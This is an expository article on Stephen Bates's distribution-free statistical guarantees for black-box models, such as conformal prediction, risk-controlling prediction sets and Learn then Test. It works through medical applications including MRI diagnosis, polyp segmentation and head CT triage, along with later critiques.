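# Stephen Bates on statistical guarantees for deploying black-box AI models

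## The problem Bates says these guarantees solve

Stephen Bates is a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Much of his work concerns how someone using a trained machine learning model can get a provable limit on its errors without understanding how it works. With several co-authors, most often Anastasios Angelopoulos, he has developed procedures that measure a model's errors on new labelled cases, then adjust its output so that the errors stay, on average, below a level the user picks. He and his co-authors present these procedures as a way to make models reliable enough for medicine and other settings where mistakes can have serious consequences.

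Bates studied statistics and mathematics at Harvard and took his PhD at Stanford under the statistician Emmanuel Candès. He was then a postdoctoral researcher with Michael I. Jordan at the University of California, Berkeley. Candès and Jordan both later wrote papers with him on the guarantees. He became an assistant professor at MIT in September 2023, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Stephen Bates*. He is also a principal investigator at MIT's Jameel Clinic, a centre for AI in health, according to the clinic's *Stephen Bates*.

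On his own page, Bates describes research that goes beyond these guarantees. He studies data from parties with something to gain, such as drug companies that sponsor their own clinical trials. He also studies data that shift because of the analyst's choices. For example, when a laboratory uses a model to choose which proteins to make, that choice determines what data it collects next. The basic guarantees don't cover shifts of this kind.

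### The terms, on one MRI scan

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) states the argument most fully. It opens with the example of a model that reads an MRI scan and estimates the probability of each of several diagnoses, including stroke and normal. A hospital that relies only on the model's inputs and outputs, and assumes nothing about the calculation in between, is using it as a *black-box model*. The ordinary practice would be to report only the most probable diagnosis.

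Suppose the hospital sets aside some scans whose diagnoses it knows and that were not used in training. These are the *calibration data*. In their tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) give 500 as an example of a suitable number. Because the developers never fitted the model to these scans, its errors on them are a fair measure of how well it does.

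The hospital uses those errors to set a cutoff, and the software then returns every diagnosis that passes it, a list called a *prediction set*. The set may contain only "normal" for an easy scan and four diagnoses, including stroke, for a hard one. Conformal prediction, the best-known method of this kind, guarantees that the set contains the true diagnosis with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. Bates and colleagues extend this guarantee to account for how serious each miss is. The user assigns a penalty to each kind of miss, which in their example is 100 for leaving out a stroke and 0.1 for leaving out "normal". The procedure then keeps the average penalty over future patients, which statisticians call the *risk*, below a chosen level.

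All of this depends on the calibration scans being like future scans. One exact form of this condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the 500 calibration scans and the next patient's scan are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new scan is then no more likely than any other to be the hardest of the 501. The 2021 paper assumes that scans are drawn independently from a single population, which satisfies exchangeability. The condition may no longer hold if a hospital replaces its scanner after calibration.

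### The argument from silent failures

Developers usually vouch for a model by reporting its accuracy on data they held back for testing. Say the MRI model is right on 95% of test scans. If future patients resemble the test patients, it will misread about one scan in twenty, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which one. The model returns a single diagnosis for the misread scan, in the same format as for the nineteen it reads correctly. Bates and colleagues call failures like this silent, and "particularly alarming in high-consequence settings".

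The model attaches a probability to each diagnosis, but these probabilities may be too unreliable for a doctor to use in deciding which diagnoses to distrust, such as a stroke call at 55%. Angelopoulos and Bates explain in the tutorial that the probabilities also come from training and may be badly overfitted, meaning too closely matched to the training examples to hold for new ones. A network can attach 99% to diagnoses that turn out right much less often than that. This is why the 2021 paper describes a lack of *reliable* uncertainty. Many models produce some signal of doubt, but a user has no grounds for trusting it until someone has checked it against fresh cases.

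One alternative is to stop using black-box models where mistakes matter and return to methods that a person can inspect. Bates and colleagues call this response reasonable but reject it in one sentence. They say it would raise "many unresolved problems" and that black-box prediction will be around for some time anyway. This is the least supported step in their argument. They do not name the problems there, and the rest is a forecast of what other people will do, which a hospital deciding about one model need not follow.

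*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a better reason for using deep neural networks. They often predict most accurately, and they can produce complicated outputs, such as the outline of an object in an image, a three-dimensional volume or the rest of a sentence. The case for using them is weak where a simple model does nearly as well.

Bates and colleagues favour keeping the model and adding reliable estimates of its uncertainty. They expect this to help with decisions that weigh risks, with audits, and with improving the model itself. They use prediction sets because anyone can build one from an existing model and a person can often make sense of the result. They trace the idea to the "tolerance regions" of 1940s statistics. Their contribution is to control many kinds of error besides the set missing the truth. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but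 the answer is less useful because a less accurate classifier needs larger sets to stay under the same error limit. A stricter limit also requires larger sets.

The promise does not quite address the complaint, though, because it covers an average over all patients, and the complaint is about individual predictions that give no warning. The size of the set is supposed to provide that warning, since the doctor can take a long list as a sign that a scan is hard. But the theorem does not guarantee that hard scans get long lists. Angelopoulos and Bates acknowledge that if the model's measure of uncertainty is pure noise, the sets will still contain the true label as often as promised, but they will be random collections of labels and therefore useless. The quality of the warning on a particular scan depends on the model and on how the user scores its uncertainty.

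*Learn then Test* ties the argument to safety more directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues call it "critical for safe deployment" to understand in which situations a model will probably go wrong and how serious its errors could be. They also call the need for new statistical tools urgent. Their example is a Facebook object detector, a program that finds and outlines things in photographs, which was then in use with no rigorous measure of its uncertainty. They say the standard statistical tools do not apply to such models. A textbook confidence interval typically starts from an assumed formula for how the data arise, and nobody has a believable one for photographs. Someone who wants a bound on the share of false findings is therefore "left without recourse".

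Bates repeats the passage almost word for word on his own page, but says there that the user has "little recourse based on the existing literature". This milder version is more accurate because tolerance regions and conformal prediction already offered some recourse, as both papers acknowledge in reviewing earlier work.

Because the procedures treat the model as a black box, a user can replace the model and recalibrate. Angelopoulos and colleagues count this as a main advantage, because it lets the method keep pace as network designs change. Bates has since extended this work to newer systems. His spring 2026 graduate course at MIT (Bates, 2026, *6.S986*) relates conformal prediction and neighbouring topics to large language models and AI agents. He was also one of six organisers of *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026), a workshop at the International Conference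 on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul that July.

The organisers asked how rigorous guarantees could help people monitor chains of models, tools and subordinate agents, and decide when to stop them. Their call for papers also invited work on systems that adapt as they run and on data that shift. In both situations, new cases may not resemble the calibration cases, as the guarantees require, so extending the guarantees to agents is harder than swapping one image classifier for another.

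### The same case in his talks and in the tutorial

The abstracts for Bates's solo talks on the 2021 paper show how he framed the work himself. He presented *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* at a Cambridge statistics seminar on 5 February (Bates, 2021). The abstract gave the purpose as "valid statistical inference in prediction tasks". It then gave a technical description of prediction sets for black-box models, which limit expected loss to a level the user specifies, with guarantees that hold for finite samples and any distribution. The demonstrations ranged from image segmentation to protein structure. The abstract did not mention medicine or safety.

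The abstract for Bates's Wharton talk, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, begins the same way and contains the same promise for any predictive model. It is undated, but its opening matches the one in Maurer's notice for the *ETH Young Data Science Researcher Seminar Zurich* (2021), where Bates spoke on 19 March.

Five days after his Zurich talk, Bates spoke at the University of Wisconsin. The abstract for that talk, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, 2021), opens differently, with the claim that better accuracy "alone does not suffice for reliable decision-making" and that anyone who deploys a model in a consequential setting must also analyse and communicate its uncertainty. The joint paper's abstract opens in much the same way. Both talks were statistics seminars, so the audience does not explain the change. Bates seems to have used the technical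 and practical openings interchangeably to introduce the same results.

The line about accuracy reappears outside his talks, at the head of the text for ICML's 2022 *Workshop on Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. That text is unsigned, so it cannot count as a statement by Bates, whose recorded role was to moderate the discussion listed as ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2022).

Angelopoulos and Bates state the problem most strongly in their tutorial. The 2021 paper describes black-box algorithms that "have begun to be deployed" in real decisions. The tutorial's first sentence describes them as "now routinely used in high-risk settings, like medical diagnostics", where users need a measure of uncertainty to avoid consequential failures. The medical stakes, previously an illustration, now give readers a reason to continue. The journal version, Angelopoulos and Bates (2023), keeps the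 sentence.

Bates has also made the case to the general public. On 29 November 2021, Wonderfest, an organisation that promotes public understanding of science, hosted his talk "Can AI Know What It Doesn't Know?" at a tavern in Novato, California. The announcement, *Uncertainty in AI* (2021), mentions self-driving cars that must decide when to brake and MRI scans that may show a tumour. It says algorithms need to be aware of their own confidence "in order to be reliable and safe".

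Those are the organiser's words. Wonderfest's profile, *Stephen Bates*, attributes a more modest belief to him, that computer systems will have to know what they don't know if artificial intelligence is to be *useful*. His own page and seminar abstracts are similarly modest, discussing reliability and error rates. The phrase about safe deployment comes from a paper with five authors.

### What "certify" covers

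*Learn then Test* certifies a threshold. The example is a model that tags a photograph with everything it shows. The model gives each possible tag a score, and the threshold decides which tags the user sees. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that they can "certify a choice of threshold" so that the false discovery rate, the expected share of returned tags that are wrong, is at most 10%. They presume that a given threshold breaks this limit, and certify it only if the calibration data give strong enough evidence against that presumption. Sometimes no threshold can be certified.

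Such a certificate covers only one model at one setting, for one measure of error and one population of cases. A limit on false tags, for example, does not limit how many true tags the model leaves out. The certificate can also be wrong, because an unlucky draw of calibration data can make a bad threshold look good. The user chooses the probability of this error in advance, and the authors suggest 10% as a representative figure.

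Angelopoulos makes a much larger claim in a talk abstract he wrote alone for a 2025 workshop at the Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) conference. He writes that high-risk uses of machine learning require uncertainty quantification "certifying the safety of the prediction algorithm". Bates was not among the speakers, and the phrase is not his. It also goes beyond what conformal prediction can prove. A method guaranteed to capture the truth 90% of the time can miss it in 10% of cases and still meet its guarantee. Whether that is safe depends on how much harm the misses do and how people use the predictions. The workshop's organisers, including Angelopoulos, put the question of whether such formal assurances are relevant in practice at all on their agenda.

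The 2021 paper comes close to the larger claim once, when Bates and colleagues say that a doctor "could safely exclude diagnoses outside the set". But with their own numbers, a loss of 100 for a missed stroke and a limit of 0.1 on the average loss, the guarantee permits one missed stroke in every thousand patients, provided the model makes no other errors. A hospital might well accept that rate, and the guarantee would give it good reason to expect no worse. The rate is an average across all patients, though, so a doctor may still have reason to test a particular patient for a diagnosis outside the set.

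## How calibration data are turned into a guarantee

Bates and his co-authors work with four related procedures. Each uses n calibration cases to choose a setting, usually a threshold, for a trained model's output. The procedures differ in which errors they can limit and in what they guarantee. Suppose a hospital has n = 1,000 calibration scans and wants an error level of α = 0.1. Some procedures also need a failure probability, δ, to allow for an unlucky draw of calibration data. The hospital sets δ to 0.1 as well.

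### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Its most widely used version, split conformal prediction, uses separate data for training and calibration. The user first picks a score for how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output. Angelopoulos and Bates use one minus the model's probability for that answer, so a diagnosis with a probability of 6% scores 0.94.

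The hospital computes this score for the true diagnosis of each calibration scan and sorts the 1,000 results from smallest to largest. It then takes the score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, so the position is 901. For a new scan, the software returns every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the 901st score. If that score is 0.94, the software returns every diagnosis with a probability of at least 6%.

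This works because exchangeability makes the unknown score of the new patient's true diagnosis equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when ranked with the calibration scores. If there are no ties, it is no higher than the 901st calibration score with probability 901/1,001, or 90.01%, and whenever it is, the set contains the true diagnosis. Using the 900th score would give 900/1,001, just short of 90%, which is why the formula uses n+1.

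This argument holds for any model, however bad, which Angelopoulos and Bates expect readers to find "too good to be true". A bad model's sets are valid because they are very large. The model gives low probabilities to many true diagnoses, so the calibration scores are high and the threshold is loose enough to include almost every diagnosis. In the extreme case where the model's output is pure noise and there are ten possible diagnoses, each has about a 90% chance of being included whether or not it is true, so a typical set lists nine of the ten. A hospital choosing between two models should compare the sizes of their sets, since both will have coverage of about 90%.

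That 90% is also an average over calibration sets, whereas a hospital calibrates once and uses the same threshold for many patients. Its long-run coverage depends on which 1,000 scans it happened to draw. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage, which Vovk derived. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, it is Beta(901, 100), with a mean of 0.9001 and a standard deviation of about 0.009, so coverage typically lies between 0.88 and 0.92. A hospital that needs at least 90% coverage from its own threshold has about a 48% chance of falling short, though usually by a small amount.

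### Risk-controlling prediction sets

The method that Bates and colleagues published in 2021 gives the hospital much better odds, and it also handles losses that aren't simply right or wrong. It requires nested sets of answers, indexed by a number λ, so that raising λ can only add answers. The loss must never rise as the set grows. One such loss is the share of objects in a photograph that the set leaves out. At the largest λ, the set must be big enough to bring the risk to zero.

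For each λ, the user averages the loss over the calibration cases. This calibration risk may fall below the true risk by chance, so the user adds a margin to get an *upper confidence bound*, which is at least as large as the true risk with probability at least 1−δ. The user then picks the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that value and all larger ones. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration data, the true risk at that λ is at most α.

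For losses between 0 and 1, the simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality and equals √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For the hospital, this margin is 0.034, so the calibration risk must be below about 0.066.

Searching over many values of λ would normally raise the chance that the bound is too low at one of them. The proof avoids this problem because the risk only falls as λ rises. Let λ* be the smallest setting whose true risk is at most α. Any setting that is too risky must lie below λ*. The procedure picks a setting only if the bound is under α at every larger value, so if it picks one that is too risky, the bound must be under α at λ*. If the risk changes continuously, the true risk at λ* equals α, so the bound there is too low. The chance of that at any one fixed point is at most δ.

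Bates and colleagues present the simple Hoeffding margin only as an illustration. For most bounded losses, they recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is tighter when the losses vary little. When each answer is either right or wrong, they recommend an exact calculation from the binomial distribution. This allows the hospital 87 misses in 1,000, so it uses the 913th score instead of the 901st. That change raises the chance of at least 90% coverage from about 52% to just over 90%.

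### Learn then Test

Some losses do not fall steadily as the threshold rises. In photo tagging, for example, raising the threshold removes tags, but the share of wrong tags among those left can go up if a removed tag was correct. *Learn then Test* can handle such losses because it tests each candidate threshold separately. Each test starts from the assumption that the threshold breaks the limit, and the threshold is certified only on strong evidence to the contrary.

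The user supplies a finite list of thresholds and a loss. For each threshold, the procedure computes a *p-value*, a number that is unlikely to be small if the true risk is above α. With Hoeffding's inequality, the p-value is exp(−2n(α−r)²) for a calibration risk r below α. Certifying every threshold with a p-value under 0.1 would be unsafe, because among many bad thresholds some are likely to pass by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, lowers the cutoff to δ divided by the number of thresholds. With 1,000 thresholds, the hospital could certify a threshold only if its calibration risk were below about 0.032.

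Angelopoulos and colleagues get better results from *fixed-sequence testing*. The user orders the thresholds from most to least promising before looking at the calibration data. The procedure then tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. Each test uses the full level δ, so the requirement returns to 0.066. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The guarantee holds even if the ordering is poor, but the search may then stop before it reaches a useful threshold.

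The output is a list of certified thresholds, possibly empty. With probability at least 1−δ, they all have risk at most α. The user can therefore choose any of them, such as the one that returns the most tags, and can use the same calibration data to choose.

The method can also limit several risks at once, by using the largest of a setting's p-values. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One threshold determined when to reject an image as unfamiliar, and another controlled the size of the prediction set. The limits were 5% for false rejections and 1% for missed labels among accepted images. With 8,000 calibration images, the system rejected more than 99% of images from a different collection, ImageNet. Their most efficient testing method broke the limits about 10% of the time, which matches the failure probability they had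 chosen.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, went back to a promise that holds on average, but kept the wider choice of losses. Their procedure needs a loss that never rises with λ and has a known maximum, B. It assumes that the next case will incur the maximum loss, averages this with the n calibration losses, and picks the smallest λ at which the result is at most α:

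(sum of calibration losses + B) / (n+1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α, averaged over calibration sets as well as new cases. For losses between 0 and 1, the hospital needs a calibration risk of at most 0.0991. If each answer is either right or wrong, that allows 99 misses and gives the 901st score again, so split conformal prediction is a special case of this method.

In the proof, a hypothetical person already knows the new case's loss and picks the smallest λ at which all 1,001 losses average no more than α. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 1,001 because the cases are exchangeable, so its expected loss at that λ is at most α. The real procedure uses the largest possible loss in place of the unknown one, so it picks a λ at least as large. A larger λ cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

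A test on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, used an α of 0.1 and 4,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share of missed objects was 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. The average was so close to the limit of 0.1 that many individual splits must have exceeded it.

The table shows what each rule demands of the hospital for losses between 0 and 1.

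| Rule | Calibration risk allowed | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 0.0991 | Risk at most 0.1 on average over calibration sets |
| Risk-controlling sets, exact binomial (right-or-wrong losses only) | 0.087 | Risk at most 0.1 with 90% probability |
| Risk-controlling sets, simple Hoeffding | 0.066 | Risk at most 0.1 with 90% probability |
| Learn then Test, simple Hoeffding, Bonferroni over 1,000 thresholds | 0.032 | Same, without a steadily falling loss |

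Part of the gap between 0.0991 and 0.066 exists because the Hoeffding procedure must keep the risk below 0.1 for 90% of calibration sets, while conformal risk control only has to keep the average risk across calibration sets below 0.1. The binomial row shows that, for right-or-wrong losses, this stricter requirement accounts for about a third of the gap. The rest comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality.

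### When the loss does not fall steadily

Conformal risk control can fail if a larger λ sometimes increases the loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever α the user chose.

In a version of their counterexample, the hospital has 100 settings that each have a true risk of 0.12, with independent errors, and one last setting that is perfectly safe. The procedure takes the first setting that makes 99 or fewer errors in 1,000 calibration cases. Each bad setting has about a 2% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 88%. The expected loss is then about 0.106, above the limit of 0.1. Making the bad settings worse and adding enough of them pushes the expected loss towards its maximum.

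The 2022 paper restores the guarantee by replacing the loss at each λ with the highest loss at that λ or any larger one, so the new loss never rises as λ increases. The resulting threshold is very conservative unless the original loss was already nearly nonincreasing.

Two papers from 2026 measure how much the original rule can go wrong. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) ties the guarantee to stability, meaning how much the risk changes when one case is added to or removed from the data used to choose the setting. If the change adds at most β on average, the user can aim for α−β and still keep the guarantee at α. For a steadily falling loss, β is zero, which gives the original theorem. For any bounded loss on a grid of settings, the possible excess shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, provided the last setting has no loss. With 1,000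 cases and about 100 settings, the formula gives 0.075, a large correction to a target of 0.1.

The correction can be much smaller for particular tasks. Angelopoulos studies models that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. For these models, β depends on how many places the threshold moves in the ranking of confidences when a single case is removed. If the largest such move averages five places, β is about 0.009 in the hospital's setting. He suggests estimating this average by resampling the calibration data, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

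In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) derive a bound on the excess risk that, for m candidate settings, grows only as √(log m / n). The bound requires independent cases and a last setting whose true risk is within the limit. They also prove that the original rule cannot do better than this rate in general. For 100 settings and 1,000 cases, the bound is 0.0563. To promise a risk of at most 0.1, the hospital would have to aim for 0.0437, so the calibration risk could be no more than about 0.043.

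That requirement is hardly easier to meet than Learn then Test's. With 100 thresholds, the Hoeffding p-value and the Bonferroni correction, Learn then Test requires a calibration risk of at most about 0.041, and its guarantee is stronger because it holds with high probability. Testing the thresholds in a well-chosen fixed order raises that limit to 0.066. At this sample size, a hospital with an irregular loss therefore gains little by accepting a guarantee that holds only on average, unless it can show that its rule is stable.

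### The Bayesian objection to averaging

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, object to guarantees that average over calibration sets, because a user has only one set. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who said that an astronaut leaving for Mars wants to know whether their own spacecraft will last, and would take little comfort from the average lifetime of an imaginary population of similar spacecraft.

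Snell and Griffiths's alternative starts from the same losses as conformal risk control. Conformal risk control averages the calibration losses and the assumed maximum loss B, giving each a weight of 1/(n+1). Snell and Griffiths draw the weights at random many times, from a distribution in which all combinations that add up to one are equally likely. This produces a range of plausible values for the risk, whose mean is exactly the quantity that conformal risk control compares with α. They instead pick the smallest λ at which, say, 95% of the values are at or below α.

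They tested the rules on 10,000 random splits of MS COCO, each with 1,000 calibration images. Conformal risk control exceeded the target risk in 43.76% of splits and averaged 2.93 labels per set. Their own rule exceeded the target in 5.11% of splits, close to the intended 5%, and averaged 3.04 labels. Risk-controlling prediction sets never exceeded it but averaged 3.57 labels.

The first figure is consistent with the theorem behind conformal risk control, which allows the risk to exceed α for individual calibration sets. But it shows that someone who reads "risk at most α" as a statement about their own threshold will often be wrong. The same criticism applies to split conformal prediction, as the Beta distribution showed.

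It applies much less to risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test, which already limit the share of calibration sets that fail. The comparison also makes the 2021 method look more wasteful than it is, because Snell and Griffiths used the Hoeffding bound, which Bates and colleagues had advised against using in practice. For right-or-wrong losses, the new rule is the same as the exact binomial rule from 2021. With k misses, the random weights on those misses and on B add up to a Beta(k+1, n−k) variable, and requiring this to be at most α with probability 1−δ gives the binomial condition. The hospital would use the 913th score under both rules. The new rule may still have an advantage for graded losses such as the share of missed objects, but the experiment did not include the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, which the new rule would need to outperform for those losses.

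Part of the objection still holds, because the 90% in a high-probability guarantee describes how often the procedure succeeds over repeated draws of calibration data, not the probability that the hospital's own threshold is safe given the scans it has. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* also criticizes some earlier methods, in its plain-language summary, for giving a single estimate where a user needs a range.

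Snell and Griffiths go too far when they say that their rule gives a probability given the observed data for any prior belief consistent with those data. Suppose an earlier trial had left the hospital 99% sure that the true risk was 0.11, and the hospital then saw 87 misses in 1,000. Their rule, set to 90%, would accept the threshold as having a risk of at most 0.1. By ordinary Bayesian updating, the hospital should still be more than 80% sure that the risk is 0.11.

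## What the guarantee offers in medicine

Bates and his co-authors offer medical evidence ranging from an invented MRI scan to nearly 10,000 head scans from a hospital. The head scans are the most realistic test, and they also show how much the guarantee depends on the quality of the calibration data.

### The MRI example

In the MRI example from Bates and colleagues, the software multiplies the model's probability for each diagnosis by the penalty for leaving that diagnosis out, then lists every diagnosis whose product passes a cutoff. Stroke has a penalty of 100, so a 1% chance of stroke gives a product of 1, while "normal" gives only 0.1 even when the model is certain of it. Any cutoff low enough to include "normal" therefore also includes stroke at a probability of 0.1%. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, no other rule that kept the risk as low would give smaller sets on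 average.

This is a sensible way to build the list, but it does not make every exclusion safe. The guarantee allows one missed stroke per thousand patients. If 1% of the scanned patients have had a stroke, that is a tenth of all the strokes. If only 0.1% have, the software could leave stroke off the list for every stroke patient and still meet the guarantee. A patient with a drooping face and slurred speech is far more likely than average to have had a stroke, so a doctor would have good reason to test for one even if the list left it out.

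Such a strict limit also requires a lot of data. When the worst loss is 100, a limit of 0.1 is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Bates and colleagues suggest about 10,000 calibration cases for that level. With a failure probability of 10%, a hospital would need about 2,300 scans even if the software missed nothing in them.

### Outlining polyps

The 2021 paper also includes an experiment on finding polyps in real medical images. Polyps are growths on the lining of the bowel that doctors look for with a camera. Bates and colleagues combined five public collections into 1,781 images with the polyps already marked. An existing network, PraNet, scores each pixel, and the calibrated threshold determines which pixels count as polyp.

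The loss is the share of a polyp's pixels that the outline misses, averaged over the polyps in the image. Missing a small polyp completely therefore raises the loss as much as missing a large one. If the loss counted all polyp pixels together, missing a tiny polyp beside a large one would barely raise it. Bates and colleagues also rescaled the scores within each suspected region by the highest score there, which makes faint polyps easier to detect.

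They repeatedly chose 1,000 images at random for calibration and tested on the other 781, with a target of 10% missed pixels and a failure probability of 10%. The procedure kept the risk at the desired level. The marked area was on average comparable in size to the polyps, so the method did not meet the target by marking most of the image. The example outlines in the paper come from an approximate version of the bound, whose guarantee becomes exact only as the number of calibration images approaches infinity.

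An average of 10% missed pixels can mean that the outline trims the edge of every polyp, or that it misses one polyp in ten entirely, which would matter much more to a doctor. The random splits ensured that the calibration and test images came from the same mix of collections, so the experiment confirms that the procedure works when its assumption holds. It does not show how a threshold set on these images would perform at a hospital with different cameras and patients.

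### Conformal triage

In the 2024 preprint *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz, Bates and seven colleagues address that problem by calibrating on a hospital's own scans. They use a model from Massachusetts General Hospital that reads head CT scans. Its developers built it to detect bleeding inside the skull, but it turned out to find other serious abnormalities too, such as tumours.

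The model gives a probability for each slice of the scan, and a second step combines these into one score for the patient. Patients above an upper threshold form the high-risk group, those below a lower threshold form the low-risk group, and the software makes no prediction for the rest. The method never builds a prediction set. It uses Learn then Test to choose the two thresholds, each with its own promise:

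- In the high-risk group, the share of patients who really have an abnormality (the *positive predictive value*, or PPV) should reach a chosen level.
- In the low-risk group, the share who really have none (the *negative predictive value*, or NPV) should reach another.

A hospital that wants both promises to hold together can split the failure probability between them.

The preprint's formal statement of the goal does not match these promises. It limits the false positive rate, the share of healthy patients whom the software flags, whereas PPV depends on the share of flagged patients who are healthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an abnormality, and the software flags 90 of them along with 5% of the healthy patients. With those 45 false alarms, the PPV is only 67%. The rule for choosing the upper threshold, however, uses only flagged scans, as a promise about PPV requires.

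Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on two sets of consecutive past scans from the hospital. A neuroradiologist with more than 30 years' experience labelled the smaller set of 827 exams. For the larger set of 9,122 exams, a program extracted labels from the written radiology reports and a neuroradiologist checked them. The team fitted its models on 3,000 exams from the larger set and also used that set to choose the thresholds. It then tested them on the larger set's remaining exams and on the smaller set.

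The comparison was a rule that a neuroradiologist designed by hand. It classifies a scan as positive if at least three slices have a probability of 0.9 or more, and negative if no more than one slice is above 0.6. An earlier study by Yoon, Pomerantz and colleagues (2023), *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm*, sorted 1,000 head scans into positive, negative and "no prediction". Of the 729 scans in its negative group, 41 showed acute bleeding.

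The table gives the results for a target PPV of 90% and a target NPV of 95%, with three ways of combining the slices.

| Exams | Method | PPV | NPV | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set | Hand-designed rule | 92% | 94% | 17% |
| Smaller set | Triage, isotonic regression | 100% | 87.3% | 4.2% |
| Smaller set | Triage, logistic regression | 97.9% | 89.3% | 8.2% |
| Smaller set | Triage, simple threshold | 100% | 94.2% | 23.3% |
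| Larger set | Hand-designed rule | 70% | 96% | 14% |
| Larger set | Triage, isotonic regression | 90.9% | 94.2% | 3.1% |
| Larger set | Triage, logistic regression | 91.4% | 94.7% | 4.8% |
| Larger set | Triage, simple threshold | 91.7% | 96.3% | 18.9% |

The larger set gives stronger evidence for the method. The hand-designed rule's PPV fell from 92% to 70% there, while all three versions of triage stayed above 90%. Two of them missed the NPV target, but by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

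On the smaller set, all three versions fell short of the NPV target. With logistic regression, more than one in ten patients in the low-risk group had an abnormality, about twice the rate the hospital had allowed. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the report-based labels used for calibration, which had probably missed some abnormalities that the expert found in the smaller set, so low-risk patients looked safer in calibration than they were. Both sets came from one hospital, so the guarantee can fail because of a difference in labelling even when the hospital stays the same.

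The abstract emphasises a fall in false positives from 233 to 8, compared with an ordinary single threshold set for an NPV of 95%. It gives these as 45% and 5% of the flagged scans, which implies that the number of flagged scans fell from about 520 to about 160, and the number of real abnormalities among them from about 285 to about 150. The other real abnormalities went into the other two groups, so precision rose, but the software flagged far fewer patients as urgent.

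Some of the preprint's other headline figures don't match its tables. According to the text, targets of 90% and 95% left 14% of scans without a prediction, but the figures in the tables are 8% and 5% for the two sets. The 14% appears in the tables for the smaller set when both targets are 95%. The text also describes 95% guarantees for both groups with only 4.9% of scans left without a prediction, but the NPV achieved in the matching row of the table was 87%.

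Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the software on past scans, so it did not affect anyone's care, although they call the work a deployment. The results give good support for recalibrating on local data and weaker support for sending low-risk patients home, which the researchers propose as one use.

### Work since the triage preprint

Bates's *Publications and preprints* still lists conformal triage as a 2024 preprint. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, a 2026 paper by another group (Li, Liu and colleagues), tested a related approach on 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within 24 months. The system used ordinary prediction sets to decide which patients to release without review. It released a patient if the set contained only "survives", and a person reviewed every other case.

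The model was developed on patients with a higher death rate, so Li and colleagues adjusted its probabilities to the lower rate before calibrating for 90% coverage. With one model, this cut the share of patients needing review from 100% to 42.5%, but the system released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%, because most patients survived and the prediction sets nearly always covered survivors. When deaths make up 22.8% of cases, 90% overall coverage guarantees only 56% coverage among the patients who die.

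Li and colleagues did not use the 2024 procedure, which directly limits the share of bad outcomes among released patients. That share was 14.8% in the lung cancer test. To certify an NPV of 95% with a failure probability of 10%, the 2024 procedure needs at least 45 low-risk calibration patients, even if none of them dies. Li and colleagues had 31 calibration patients in total, so the procedure could not have certified any releases.

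*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) makes the related criticism that conformal prediction is the wrong tool for choosing which cases a model should answer. This criticism is relevant to the lung cancer system, but Angelopoulos and colleagues had already dropped prediction sets to avoid this problem.

Li and colleagues began with 211 patients and excluded, among others, those whose follow-up ended before 24 months while they were still alive. This tends to inflate the death rate, because patients who died early are counted while survivors with less than two years of follow-up are not. Such gaps, which statisticians call *censoring*, are often found in data on how long something takes to happen. *Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data* (2024) explains that the exact time may be unknown because a study ended or a participant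 withdrew.

Bates also has a 20-minute talk on this subject listed in the programme for *Uncertainty Quantification, Conformal Prediction, and Distribution-Free Inference*, an American Statistical Association session on 3 August 2026. His speaker page gives the title, "Distribution-free uncertainty quantification with time-to-event data", but no abstract. ML Anthology's *Bates, Stephen*, a list of his machine learning papers up to 2026, includes none on the topic.

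Other researchers have published methods for such data. *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* (2025) treats censoring as a failure of exchangeability and reweights the calibration patients to correct for it. The method then tests whether a new patient will survive past a chosen date. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, adapt risk control to select cancer patients who are likely to survive past such a date.

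### How people use prediction sets

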